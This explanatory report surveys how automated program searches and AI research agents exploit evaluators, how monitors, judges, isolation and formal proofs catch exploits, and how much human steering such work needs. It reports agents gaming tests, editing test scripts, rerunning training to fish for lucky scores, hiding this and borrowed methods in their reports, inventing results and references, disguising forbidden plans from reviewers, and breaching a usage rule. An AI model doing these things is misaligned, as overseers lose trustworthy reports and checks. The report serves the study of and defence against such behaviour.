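| Method | Exploits detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 7 of 14 | 4 honest mistakes |
| Detecting changes to test files | 1 of 14 | Several harmless deletions |
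| GPT-5 as judge (two of the three agents) | All but 2 of about a dozen | 3 |

The held-out tests were meant to catch solutions that pass the visible tests but fail new ones. Of the seven exploits they missed, three failed the visible tests, so a search would be unlikely to select them. The other four passed both sets of tests. One was a correct solution from Google's Gemini, which had edited the test script while working on the problem, and three were on problems with faulty tests.

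Anthropic's Claude Code also wrote three solutions that used shortcuts to pass every test without solving the general problem. Gabor and colleagues count these separately from exploits, but such shortcuts would cause the same problem in a search for a general algorithm. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had some of the same gaps.

Checking for file changes found little because nearly all the exploits were answers written directly into the solution. Gemini did delete files, but only to clean up after its solutions had already passed.

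The language model judge did best, and its only two misses were on the same problem, which had an incorrect test. But contest programs are short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges less reliable on larger codebases. People reviewed only 27 problems in full and spot-checked some of the rest, so the count probably leaves out any exploit that every automatic method missed. The true miss rates could therefore be higher.

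Held-out tests also lose their value if the search can learn from them. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that rewrites the software around a coding agent to make the agent's code both functional and secure. One variant scored 100% on the 30 tasks that the search used, compared with 46.7% for the original software, but the score was an artifact. Other variants, produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine's method, hard-coded how often each kind of crash occurred in those tasks. The researchers therefore judge security on tasks that the search is not optimizing. If people repeatedly use the same held-out tasks to choose between variants, those tasks gradually become part of the evaluator too.

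### What a checked proof guarantees

The three-dimensional Kakeya sets that Georgiev and colleagues found with AlphaEvolve show how a result can move from tests on examples to a guarantee. For each prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one program builds a set with three parts:

- the points (x, (a + b)/2 − x² − g, (a − b)/2), for every x and every a and b in S
- the points (0, y, z) for which y + z² is in S
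- the points (0, y, 0), for every y

All arithmetic wraps around at p. Here g is (p − 1)/4, and S contains the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by p, including 0.

The mathematicians checked Deep Think's proof and its formula for the number of points by comparing the formula with the actual count for several primes. For p = 5, S is {0, 1, 4}, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 choices of a and b, so each of the four layers where x is not 0 has 9 points. The layer where x is 0 has 17 points, including those from the other two parts. The total is 4 × 9 + 17 = 53, which matches the formula.

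Agreement on several primes made the mathematicians more confident, but it could not rule out an error for a larger prime. In one case they had AlphaProof rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and from results already proved. This guarantee covers infinitely many primes, and it does not depend on how many candidates the search tried or on whether anyone trusts the AI systems that wrote the proof.

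A proof can also rule out exploits that a numerical test misses. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that checked a condition, such as a function being positive, only at selected points. A function could pass by being positive at those points and negative in between, but it could not be proved positive everywhere.

Lean can't check whether people stated the right theorem. If the formal definition of a Kakeya set accidentally left out some directions, a smaller set might satisfy it, and Lean would accept a valid proof about the wrong kind of set. Someone who understands the problem still has to read the definitions and the final statement, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. The theorem also does not establish whether the set is the smallest possible or whether anyone had found it before.

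In 2025, AlphaProof could handle only proofs that were simple enough and used facts already in Lean's library. People had to check the four- and five-dimensional proofs by hand, and in four dimensions they had no exact formula to compare with computed sizes.

Proof is useful only where people can state exactly what they want. People can prove that an algorithm sorts every list correctly, but not that an optimizer will train next year's language models faster than AdamW.

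### How scale weakens an imperfect check

The earlier calculation assumed that one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest candidate. If a check misses a fraction m of these exploits, the chance that at least one gets through among N independent candidates is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × m)ᴺ

| Candidates | No check | Check catches 90% | Check catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% | 18% | 2% |
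| 20,000 | Almost 100% | 86% | 18% |
| 200,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 86% |

A check that catches 90% of exploits makes a search of 2,000 candidates much safer, but searching 20,000 candidates with the check is as risky as searching 2,000 without it.

Combining two checks helps if they miss different exploits. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of exploits will together catch 99%. If both are language models with similar training, they may miss the same exploits, in which case the second will add little.

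A judge whose answers vary from one reading to the next is also vulnerable because an evolving population can contain many near-copies of the same exploit. If the judge has a 10% chance of missing the exploit each time, the chance that at least one of 20 copies passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A check that always gives the same answer would either reject all 20 or accept all 20.

More capable proposers can raise the rate of exploits. Suppose that 7.8% of candidates were exploits, which is the share Vesper's reviewer flagged, and that the reviewer caught 90% of them. Among 338 independent candidates, there would be a 93% chance of missing at least one exploit. Vesper's candidates were related, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that exploits can get past a fairly good reviewer even in a search with only hundreds of candidates.

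Larger searches also produce more false alarms. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of honest solutions in EvilGenie. At that rate, a search with 20,000 candidates would produce about 200 false alarms for people to review. They could save time by examining only the winner, but if it is an exploit, few honest candidates may be left to replace it.

### Which safeguards need renewing

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much isolation and repeated repair each contribute to preventing exploits. They first moved the evaluator into a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's output files. Then one language model, given the evaluator's code, looked for exploits, and another repaired each flaw the first one found. The system kept a repair only if honest solutions still passed.

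The researchers then told stronger models to cheat on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of tests for AI agents. The table shows how often attacks by Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

| What the attacker knew | Original test | After isolation | After isolation and repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The evaluator's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

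Isolating the evaluator stopped most of the known exploits, but it hardly affected an attacker who could read the evaluator's code. An isolated evaluator still has to receive the agent's work to score it. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in an astronomy library, and the evaluator accepted the whole project folder. An agent could therefore include its own tests, which replaced the real ones. The first repair was to accept only the file that contained the bug.

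Repeated repair worked better than a single round of repair based on up to 15 successful attacks. Attackers who knew the code succeeded 83.3% of the time after the single round and 63.1% of the time after repeated repair. Dropping the checks that protect honest solutions lowered the single-round figure to 72.5%, but it also lowered the share of honest attempts that passed from 93.8% to 83.0%. With repeated repair, 91.2% of honest attempts passed. The model doing the repairs was weaker than the attackers, which is encouraging for people who want to prepare tests for future models, but 63.1% is still a high success rate for attacks.

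In earlier work by an overlapping team, Zhong and colleagues used a similar loop to reduce the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench. KernelBench's tasks share one evaluator, so a repair for one task protects the others, whereas Terminal Bench's tasks vary much more and each can have its own flaws.

One KernelBench exploit produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times by slowing down the reference program instead of speeding up the kernel. Attackers who could read the evaluator's code succeeded with this trick twice, while nobody succeeded with it in 49 attempts without the code. Hiding the code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine paper did, can therefore delay an exploit but can't rule it out, because anyone who knows that speedup is a ratio of two running times could think of slowing down the reference program.

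Safeguards that recognize exploits need the most upkeep. People have to update judges, reviewers and lists of known tricks after each new exploit, and sometimes the update is exploited too. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models improve an agent's software, added a control against looking up answers on the web, then needed a second one against attempts to evade the first. Held-out tests also need replacing once people have used them to choose between candidates.

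Isolation, fixed conditions and exact checks (such as the limit on the sum of the radii) don't weaken when a search tries more candidates, but a larger search is more likely to find any gap they leave. People also have to review these safeguards whenever the task or the files that cross the isolation boundary change. They don't have to redo a checked proof unless they need a different theorem.

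## How much human work keeps a search on target?

Most of the human work goes into deciding what a search should score, and people often have to redo it after seeing the results. The 11 mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues kept revising their problems because AlphaEvolve misinterpreted or exploited them. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) of University College Dublin let an agent run about 100 experiments and recorded when they stepped in. They rarely did, but the agent's longest plateau ended only after they changed its instructions and tools.

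### A study of 11 mathematicians

Bäuerle and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve. They spent nine months building an interface for it with help from experts inside the company, then gave the interface to mathematicians who were faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe. Some of the mathematicians rarely wrote code. Each had a 45-minute introduction, then worked on their own problems in combinatorics, geometry or probability and could ask the developers for help in a shared chat.

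Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed participants after three or four weeks, collected the chat messages and logged every experiment. Two of the researchers separately labeled recurring themes in the interviews and messages, then compared their labels. The study is mostly qualitative. Participants ran 2,300 experiments in three months, about 209 per person or more than two a day each, but the researchers do not report how many hours people spent on them.

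### Finding out what to ask for

A user sets up an experiment by describing a problem in ordinary language. A language model then writes a starting program, an evaluation function and usually code to visualize the results. The user can test all of this briefly before launching a search that may run for days.

Most users wrote a short description and expected the first setup to be wrong. One "deliberately didn't spend too long" on the description because it seemed easier to look at the system's setup and correct it. People often noticed a missing requirement only when they saw a result that violated it. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process intentmaking, which means working out a goal by repeatedly trying to specify it.

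In one case, a user wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes as possible (the equivalent of flat surfaces in any number of dimensions). The score gave a solution with six hyperplanes no credit for being close to a solution with five, so the search got no signal that it was making progress. The user considered giving credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. A developer suggested a large penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favoring complete ones. The discussion drew on the user's knowledge of why near-solutions could mislead and the developer's knowledge of what kind of score helps a search make progress.

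### Exploits and the critique agent

One candidate created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. If an evaluator rewards long lists of valid points, for example, a candidate could return ten points in a list that has its length set to 1,000. Locking the evaluator doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator still gets the length from a list the candidate made.

The interface includes a critique agent, a language model that reviews an experiment's setup before the search begins, using a prompt that lists patterns known to lead to exploits. Users said it helped them find flaws in their evaluation functions sooner. Exploits were still common once the searches were running, and one user said that often, when a search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating." The agent works from mistakes that people have already seen, and it has no candidates to examine when it reviews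 the evaluator. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many exploits it caught or missed, and they acknowledge that they have little evidence of how well their tools work.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, one of the papers that came out of the study, shows how much work this left for the user. In it, Gergely Bérczi simulated a process that simplifies singularities, the points where a geometric shape is not smooth. He wanted a formula that gives each stage a rank that keeps falling. If the rank can fall only a limited number of times, the process must end.

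Some early candidate formulas used the number of exceptional divisors, which are objects the process creates as it goes. That number works like a clock, so a formula can use it to count down without measuring any real simplification. Bérczi limited the formulas to a fixed list of measurements of the current state and required them to give the same answer when run twice on the same input.

Later, he deliberately gave the formulas more information about the divisors present at each stage, because in the established theory the divisors legitimately carry the history of the process. He needed to know that theory to tell a useful measurement from an exploit. A general checklist would probably not separate the two correctly.

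Bérczi ran about eleven experiments, each lasting three hours to two days, and writes that redesigning the scoring and the tests took more time than anything else. His first evaluator required the rank to fall at every step. Ranks in these problems can stall for a while, so this rule rejected every promising formula. He changed it to require a new low at least once every five steps.

He also added harder tests whenever a formula passed too easily. One formula passed all 71 tests, but he then found a counterexample to a conjecture he had based on it. He expanded the set to 100 tests, including the counterexample, and the search found a new formula that passed them all. His main results are still conjectures.

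### Judging a run from curves and pictures

Users checked a new search several times on the first day to make sure it was running, and then about once a day or less. A search could produce tens of thousands of programs, so users looked first at how the best score had changed. Very small gains could come from chance or rounding errors, while a sudden jump suggested a new strategy. Some users knew in advance which score would be interesting and could tell when a run was unlikely to reach it.

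Users then looked at the objects the programs had constructed, often as pictures. A language model's short summaries were vague but helped users decide which programs to examine more closely. Some users let a successful search continue to see whether a simpler solution would appear.

Pictures can be enough when people want only the object, not the program that produced it. But a language model had usually written the code that made the pictures, so a user who didn't read code had to trust that the pictures were accurate.

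The participants had unusually good conditions. They had no strict limits on computing, they could ask the developers for help, and they worked on problems whose answers a computer can check. Someone with a small budget would have to get the evaluator right in fewer attempts.

### Ten weeks with one agent in Dublin

Safdar and Saadeldin gave a single language model agent every role in a research project, from proposing changes to interpreting results. The agent tried to improve an image network in which attention compares channels (the network's separate feature maps) instead of positions in the image. They chose this unusual design partly because it appears much less often in language models' training data, so some of the agent's assumptions were likely to be wrong.

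In each round, the agent read its research log, proposed one change and trained the network. It kept the change if accuracy beat the best result so far and otherwise restored the previous version. The project moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of object, and then to ImageNet. It took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

*MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for materials science, distinguishes repairs that people make once and reuse from steering that every new project needs. The last column of the table applies this distinction to the interventions that Safdar and Saadeldin recorded.

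| When | What people did | How often a project would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Set the question, the limits and the experimental procedure | Every time |
| First CIFAR-10 stage | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job | Once |
| Before the second CIFAR-10 stage | Gave access to papers and code, allowed changes to the network's code, and required a source for each idea or a statement that it had none | Once |
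| Before CIFAR-100 | Allowed a larger network and told the agent to retune its training settings | Every time |
| During CIFAR-100 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes | Every time |
| During CIFAR-100 | Made the agent read its full log each session and keep a summary | Once |
| Before ImageNet | Asked for bold ideas, required a check of their novelty and suggested five directions | Every time |
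| Start of ImageNet | Set the new benchmark and its tests | Every time |
| End | Stopped the project | Every time |

Safdar and Saadeldin call this a complete record and say that people never made tactical decisions, such as choosing the next experiment. The five suggested directions came close to such decisions, since the agent later tried versions of all of them.

The table also leaves out the one to two hours a day that people spent watching for failures while the agent was active. If the agent was active for all ten weeks, that is 70 to 140 hours, or roughly an hour per experiment. The table omits the scripts they wrote to fix problems that instructions had not prevented, too. For example, the agent tried to train networks on a shared login computer although its brief prohibited this, so they added a script to block such attempts.

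### What happens when a search keeps only improvements

The agent's first and most successful change added feed-forward layers, a standard part of Transformers, and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.67% to 91.08%. After 13 experiments, accuracy had reached 94.11%. The next 29 experiments added only 0.99 points, and the last 12 added nothing. Nearly all of them adjusted settings instead of changing the network's code.

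People then gave the agent access to papers and allowed it to change the code. Over the next 21 experiments, accuracy rose by another 1.49 points to 96.59%, about twice as fast per experiment as during the plateau. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%.

The timing suggests that the wider range of options helped, but people had changed the tools and the instructions at the same time. The new permission alone could explain much of the increase in code changes. No second run continued without the changes, so nobody knows whether the agent would have escaped the plateau anyway.

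Safdar and Saadeldin argue that keeping only improvements made the agent greedy, meaning it always took the next small gain. Such a search discards a change that does harm at first, even if it would help later in combination with another.

*GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes searches in which agents tried to improve a small language model. One search tried a deeper network, which did worse because the training batches were too large for it. The search kept this version anyway, and after finding that smaller batches helped, it returned to the deeper network and improved it. A greedy search on the same task made no progress in the second half of its 100 experiments, while three searches that kept several versions continued to improve. Each method ran only once.

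Larger comparisons give less clear results. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents three times on each of 18 machine learning tasks, with the same language model and number of steps. The greedy agent nearly tied for first, with an average improvement of 0.192 on their scale, compared with 0.193 for a much more complicated tree search. The greedy agent did best where improvements were common but fell to sixth where they were rare. A seventh agent, which started greedily and explored several branches once it stopped improving, scored 0.208. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) found no benefit from more elaborate methods on four other tasks, even though those methods used two to three times as many evaluations.

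The rule therefore only partly explains the plateaus in Dublin. After a bold idea failed, the agent returned to small changes for several rounds, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. On ImageNet, it wrote that it should switch to a "fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation of the same one. That stage raised accuracy by only 0.26 points.

The rule also set no minimum size for an improvement, so it could keep changes that scored higher only by chance. One accepted change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.01 points, or one image in a test set of 10,000. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a stricter rule, used at Meta for an agent that improved a search-ranking model. The researchers trained a reference model alongside each batch of candidates to measure random variation, and the agent kept a candidate only if it beat the reference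 by a set margin.

### What the agent rediscovered and overturned

The agent found through its own experiments that deeper networks did better than wider ones of the same size, and that feed-forward layers are essential even when a network uses only channel attention. Both results are close to published findings. The agent had not looked up the relevant papers first, but its language model's training data may have covered them. Safdar and Saadeldin leave open whether the agent worked out the results itself or repeated them from training.

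The agent also rejected the standard practice in vision Transformers of splitting attention into several heads that work in parallel. It tried this twice, and accuracy fell by 1.13 and 0.36 points. It suggested that because channel attention compares channels by their values across the whole image, splitting those values leaves each head with too little information. This is plausible, but the agent came up with it after seeing the results. Safdar and Saadeldin also credit an earlier network, XCiT, with the choice the agent made, so the finding was not new.

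Some of the agent's findings reversed when the task changed. On CIFAR-10, it gained 0.68 points by turning off Mixup and a related technique, which blend training images. On CIFAR-100, with a larger network, it gained 0.77 points by turning a mild form of Mixup back on. Its findings about two other training settings also reversed. The agent had carried its old settings over to the new task and rechecked them only because people told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions under which each finding holds and automatically retesting the most important ones when those conditions change, but they have not tested this.

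### Which parts needed an expert

People can notice that a search has stalled without knowing much about its subject. *Pando* (2026) describes an agent that worked for 25.5 hours on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and received 22 messages from people. The most useful message, an instruction to try radical approaches, ended a plateau, although the agent came up with the successful approach itself.

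Software can do some of this work too. The best agent in the comparison by Zou and colleagues detected when its own progress had stalled. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, a language model wrote new search rules that forced the agent to try directions it usually avoided. Searches with these rules lowered the loss by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.009 for the ordinary loop, but results varied widely between runs.

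Judging whether a score measures the right thing takes more expertise. Meta's first agent was rewarded for predicting clicks, including obvious ones from people who were already looking for a particular page. Its gains did not reliably carry over to the live product. The engineers replaced this score with one based on what had predicted success in earlier live tests. The agent's best model then increased the number of searches by 0.23% in a test with real users, but it also made results appear more slowly. The new score did not include speed, so people had to notice the slowdown and decide whether to accept it.

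Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, though they give no measurements. They also say that setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, which seems to conflict with Bérczi's experience. This may be because most of their problems already had a clear quantity to improve, while Bérczi had to work out what a good ranking formula should do. Bérczi writes in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) that the mathematician still has to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics, interpret what the search finds, and prove that it holds in general.

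Deciding when to stop can be hard even for experts. Safdar and Saadeldin ended their project when the agent's ideas stopped helping on ImageNet. They could not tell how much of the long plateau on CIFAR-100 came from a lack of better designs and how much from the agent's tendency to avoid bold ones.

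## Does the pattern hold when AI agents carry out AI research?

Most of the pattern holds. Agents that carry out AI research make the most progress when people give them a good evaluator. They build mainly on known methods, and some of them exploit their tests. But these agents also write up their own results, and their papers often contain inflated scores, false references or conclusions that the experiments don't support. Other agents can catch many of these errors, more reliably if they run the code instead of only reading the paper.

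### When the output is a claim

A program search returns a program and its score, while a research agent may choose its own question, design the experiments and write a paper about the results. Suppose it writes that a new training method raises accuracy by 2 points because it makes the gradients less noisy. That statement and the decision to publish it involve several claims, each of which needs a different check.

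| Claim | How people could check it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy was 2 points higher | Compare the paper with the logs, or rerun the code |
| The method caused the difference | Train with and without it, using several random seeds |
| Less noisy gradients explain the gain | Change only the noise and measure the effect |
| The method is new | Search the literature |
| The result matters | Ask people who know the field |

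An evaluator can confirm the score, but someone has to design further experiments to test what caused it. Whether the result is new and important remains partly a matter of judgment.

The agent can also mislead readers by leaving things out. A 2-point gain means less if the agent tried 100 methods and reported only the best. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, found that 67% disclosed how many attempts they had made and how they chose among them, but only 38% disclosed how they had checked that their results were new.

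### How much research agents already do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Some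 researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

These figures describe tasks that people assigned. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, so the figures give little information about whether agents can choose good questions.

The effect on published discoveries is uneven so far. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that people are discovering software security flaws much faster than before, and mathematical results somewhat faster. It finds no dramatic acceleration in optimizations, which are the closest of the three to the searches in earlier sections. The comparison covers only public discoveries, and AI companies may have others they haven't published.

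### Ten alignment failures with a score

The strongest results come from a project in which people could measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior in small language models. The project was part of an Anthropic fellowship program, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

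For each behavior, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked that the code followed the rules and matched the paper. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

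The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If training raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7, it closes half the gap to 1. The evaluator combines these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the n-th root. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 0% of the gaps on three benchmarks therefore gets 0, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 33%. This prevents an agent from winning by improving its scores on some benchmarks and ignoring another.

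| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets demographic groups shape its text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
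| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds confident when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The improvements carried over to new tests. Models trained with the top method for each failure beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke the bad behavior, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

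The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, but this check could miss real losses. On a test of following instructions, all ten winning methods lowered the score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With a sample of 200 prompts, each drop on its own could have been noise. But if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged. The agents had no incentive to avoid losses too small for the check to detect.

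In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and produced a model that scored 65% on a combined audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only behaviors that the researchers knew to test.

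### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The team then implemented each idea and used it in three training runs.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%.

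But the people never saw a score, so they couldn't revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it also benefited from random variation. The comparison shows that a long search with feedback beats a single proposal without it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner likewise don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and suggest that people build the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

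In another experiment, the team started 30 new runs from human ideas and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Both had access to the same survey of the literature, so the result shows only that the human ideas added little to what the agents could already read.

The agents relied heavily on that literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly with the standard method that DiscoPOP modified. Without the literature survey, the best result on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although the team ran each version only once.

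A language model rated the winning methods about as novel as the human ideas, with scores of 39 versus 36 for sycophancy and 42 versus 41 for power seeking. When the team accepted only methods that the judge rated as novel, the ratings rose to 64 and 66, and the benchmark scores were at least as good. In the open-ended conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

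### Cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts

After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' records, including their reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted essentially the same model to try for a better score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fit more than one category.

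Only one of these attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. Most offered only a small advantage, unlike the evaluator flaws that let a useless program get a perfect score. The rate also depends on the monitor, which used the same model as the agents and may have missed the same things they did. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that an agent more determined to raise its score might tamper with the scoring or choose its runs selectively.

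Agents found more serious exploits in an earlier Anthropic study, where nine of them worked on training a strong model with the help of a weaker teacher. According to The Decoder, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and used that instead of the teacher. Another extracted labels from the test. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as one trained on correct labels. The best method scored 0.94 on new math tasks but only 0.47 on code, and its gains disappeared when Anthropic tried it in production.

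### Rediscovering a method invented by people

In a test called InnovationEval, the research institute Epoch AI examined whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

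Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but its method made training much slower. The figure was 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains outside the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods the model had access to.

The agents' reports made their results look better than they were. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns briefly and only for some measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

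Suppose an agent runs a new method ten times and compares the best score with a single run of the old method. If random variation between training runs has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the new method's true average. A useless change will therefore look like an improvement of about 1.5 points.

Both reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. They gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that did little and barely mentioned the older work the agents had used. Most individual statements were accurate, so a reader could not have found the problem by checking each sentence. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents cheated deliberately or were confused.

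Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, also failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but left this out of its report. These agents had the main idea but couldn't fully implement it, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

InnovationEval covers only one invention so far, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Its results are also compatible with those of Chen, Wen and Kirchner because the tasks differed. For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the small model with the most room for improvement and let the agents use published remedies, while the agents in InnovationEval started from a strong method and had to come up with a new one.

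### Papers that look better without their code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write complete papers. In its ResearchArena setup, an agent receives a computer science topic and a few short guidelines, then chooses an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. Three agents each worked on 13 topics three times, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

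An AI reviewer first scored the papers without seeing any code. The agents then reviewed all 117 papers with access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files. The scores run from 0 to 10.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
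| Paper conflicts with code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Nonexistent or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's average score of 5.45 falls between the averages that the same AI reviewer gave to rejected papers (5.34) and accepted papers (5.59) at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Those two averages are so close that the AI reviewer could hardly distinguish good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers had given the same rejected papers an average of 5.02 and the accepted ones 6.54.

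The drop in the second row is harder to interpret. Different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, so access to the code may not explain the whole drop. Some human papers might also have lost points in the second kind of review, but none went through it. The conflicts between papers and files are firmer evidence, since checking a paper's numbers against the saved results takes little judgment. In some cases, Kimi Code had invented results or reported comparisons it never ran.

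Codex had the fewest false results, partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. Giving it eight faster GPUs didn't help, so its choice of experiments was probably a bigger problem than its computing power. Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

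A later study found similar problems. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories examined 135 papers written by nine AI agents and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Only three of the agents produced any papers that passed the integrity review.

However, agents don't always exaggerate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference. The agents began with more appealing claims, then dropped them for negative results. Agents working under a coordinating agent misreported results five times, but the coordinator, which had been instructed to check their work, caught all five.

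The resulting papers were still poor. *Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Lab, 2026) reports that the people who wrote the original papers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they completed the engineering without help, but they misjudged what a publishable result requires, were slow to abandon bad directions and responded unimaginatively when a study's design didn't work. An honest report of a weak experiment is much more useful than a false one, but it doesn't answer the research question.

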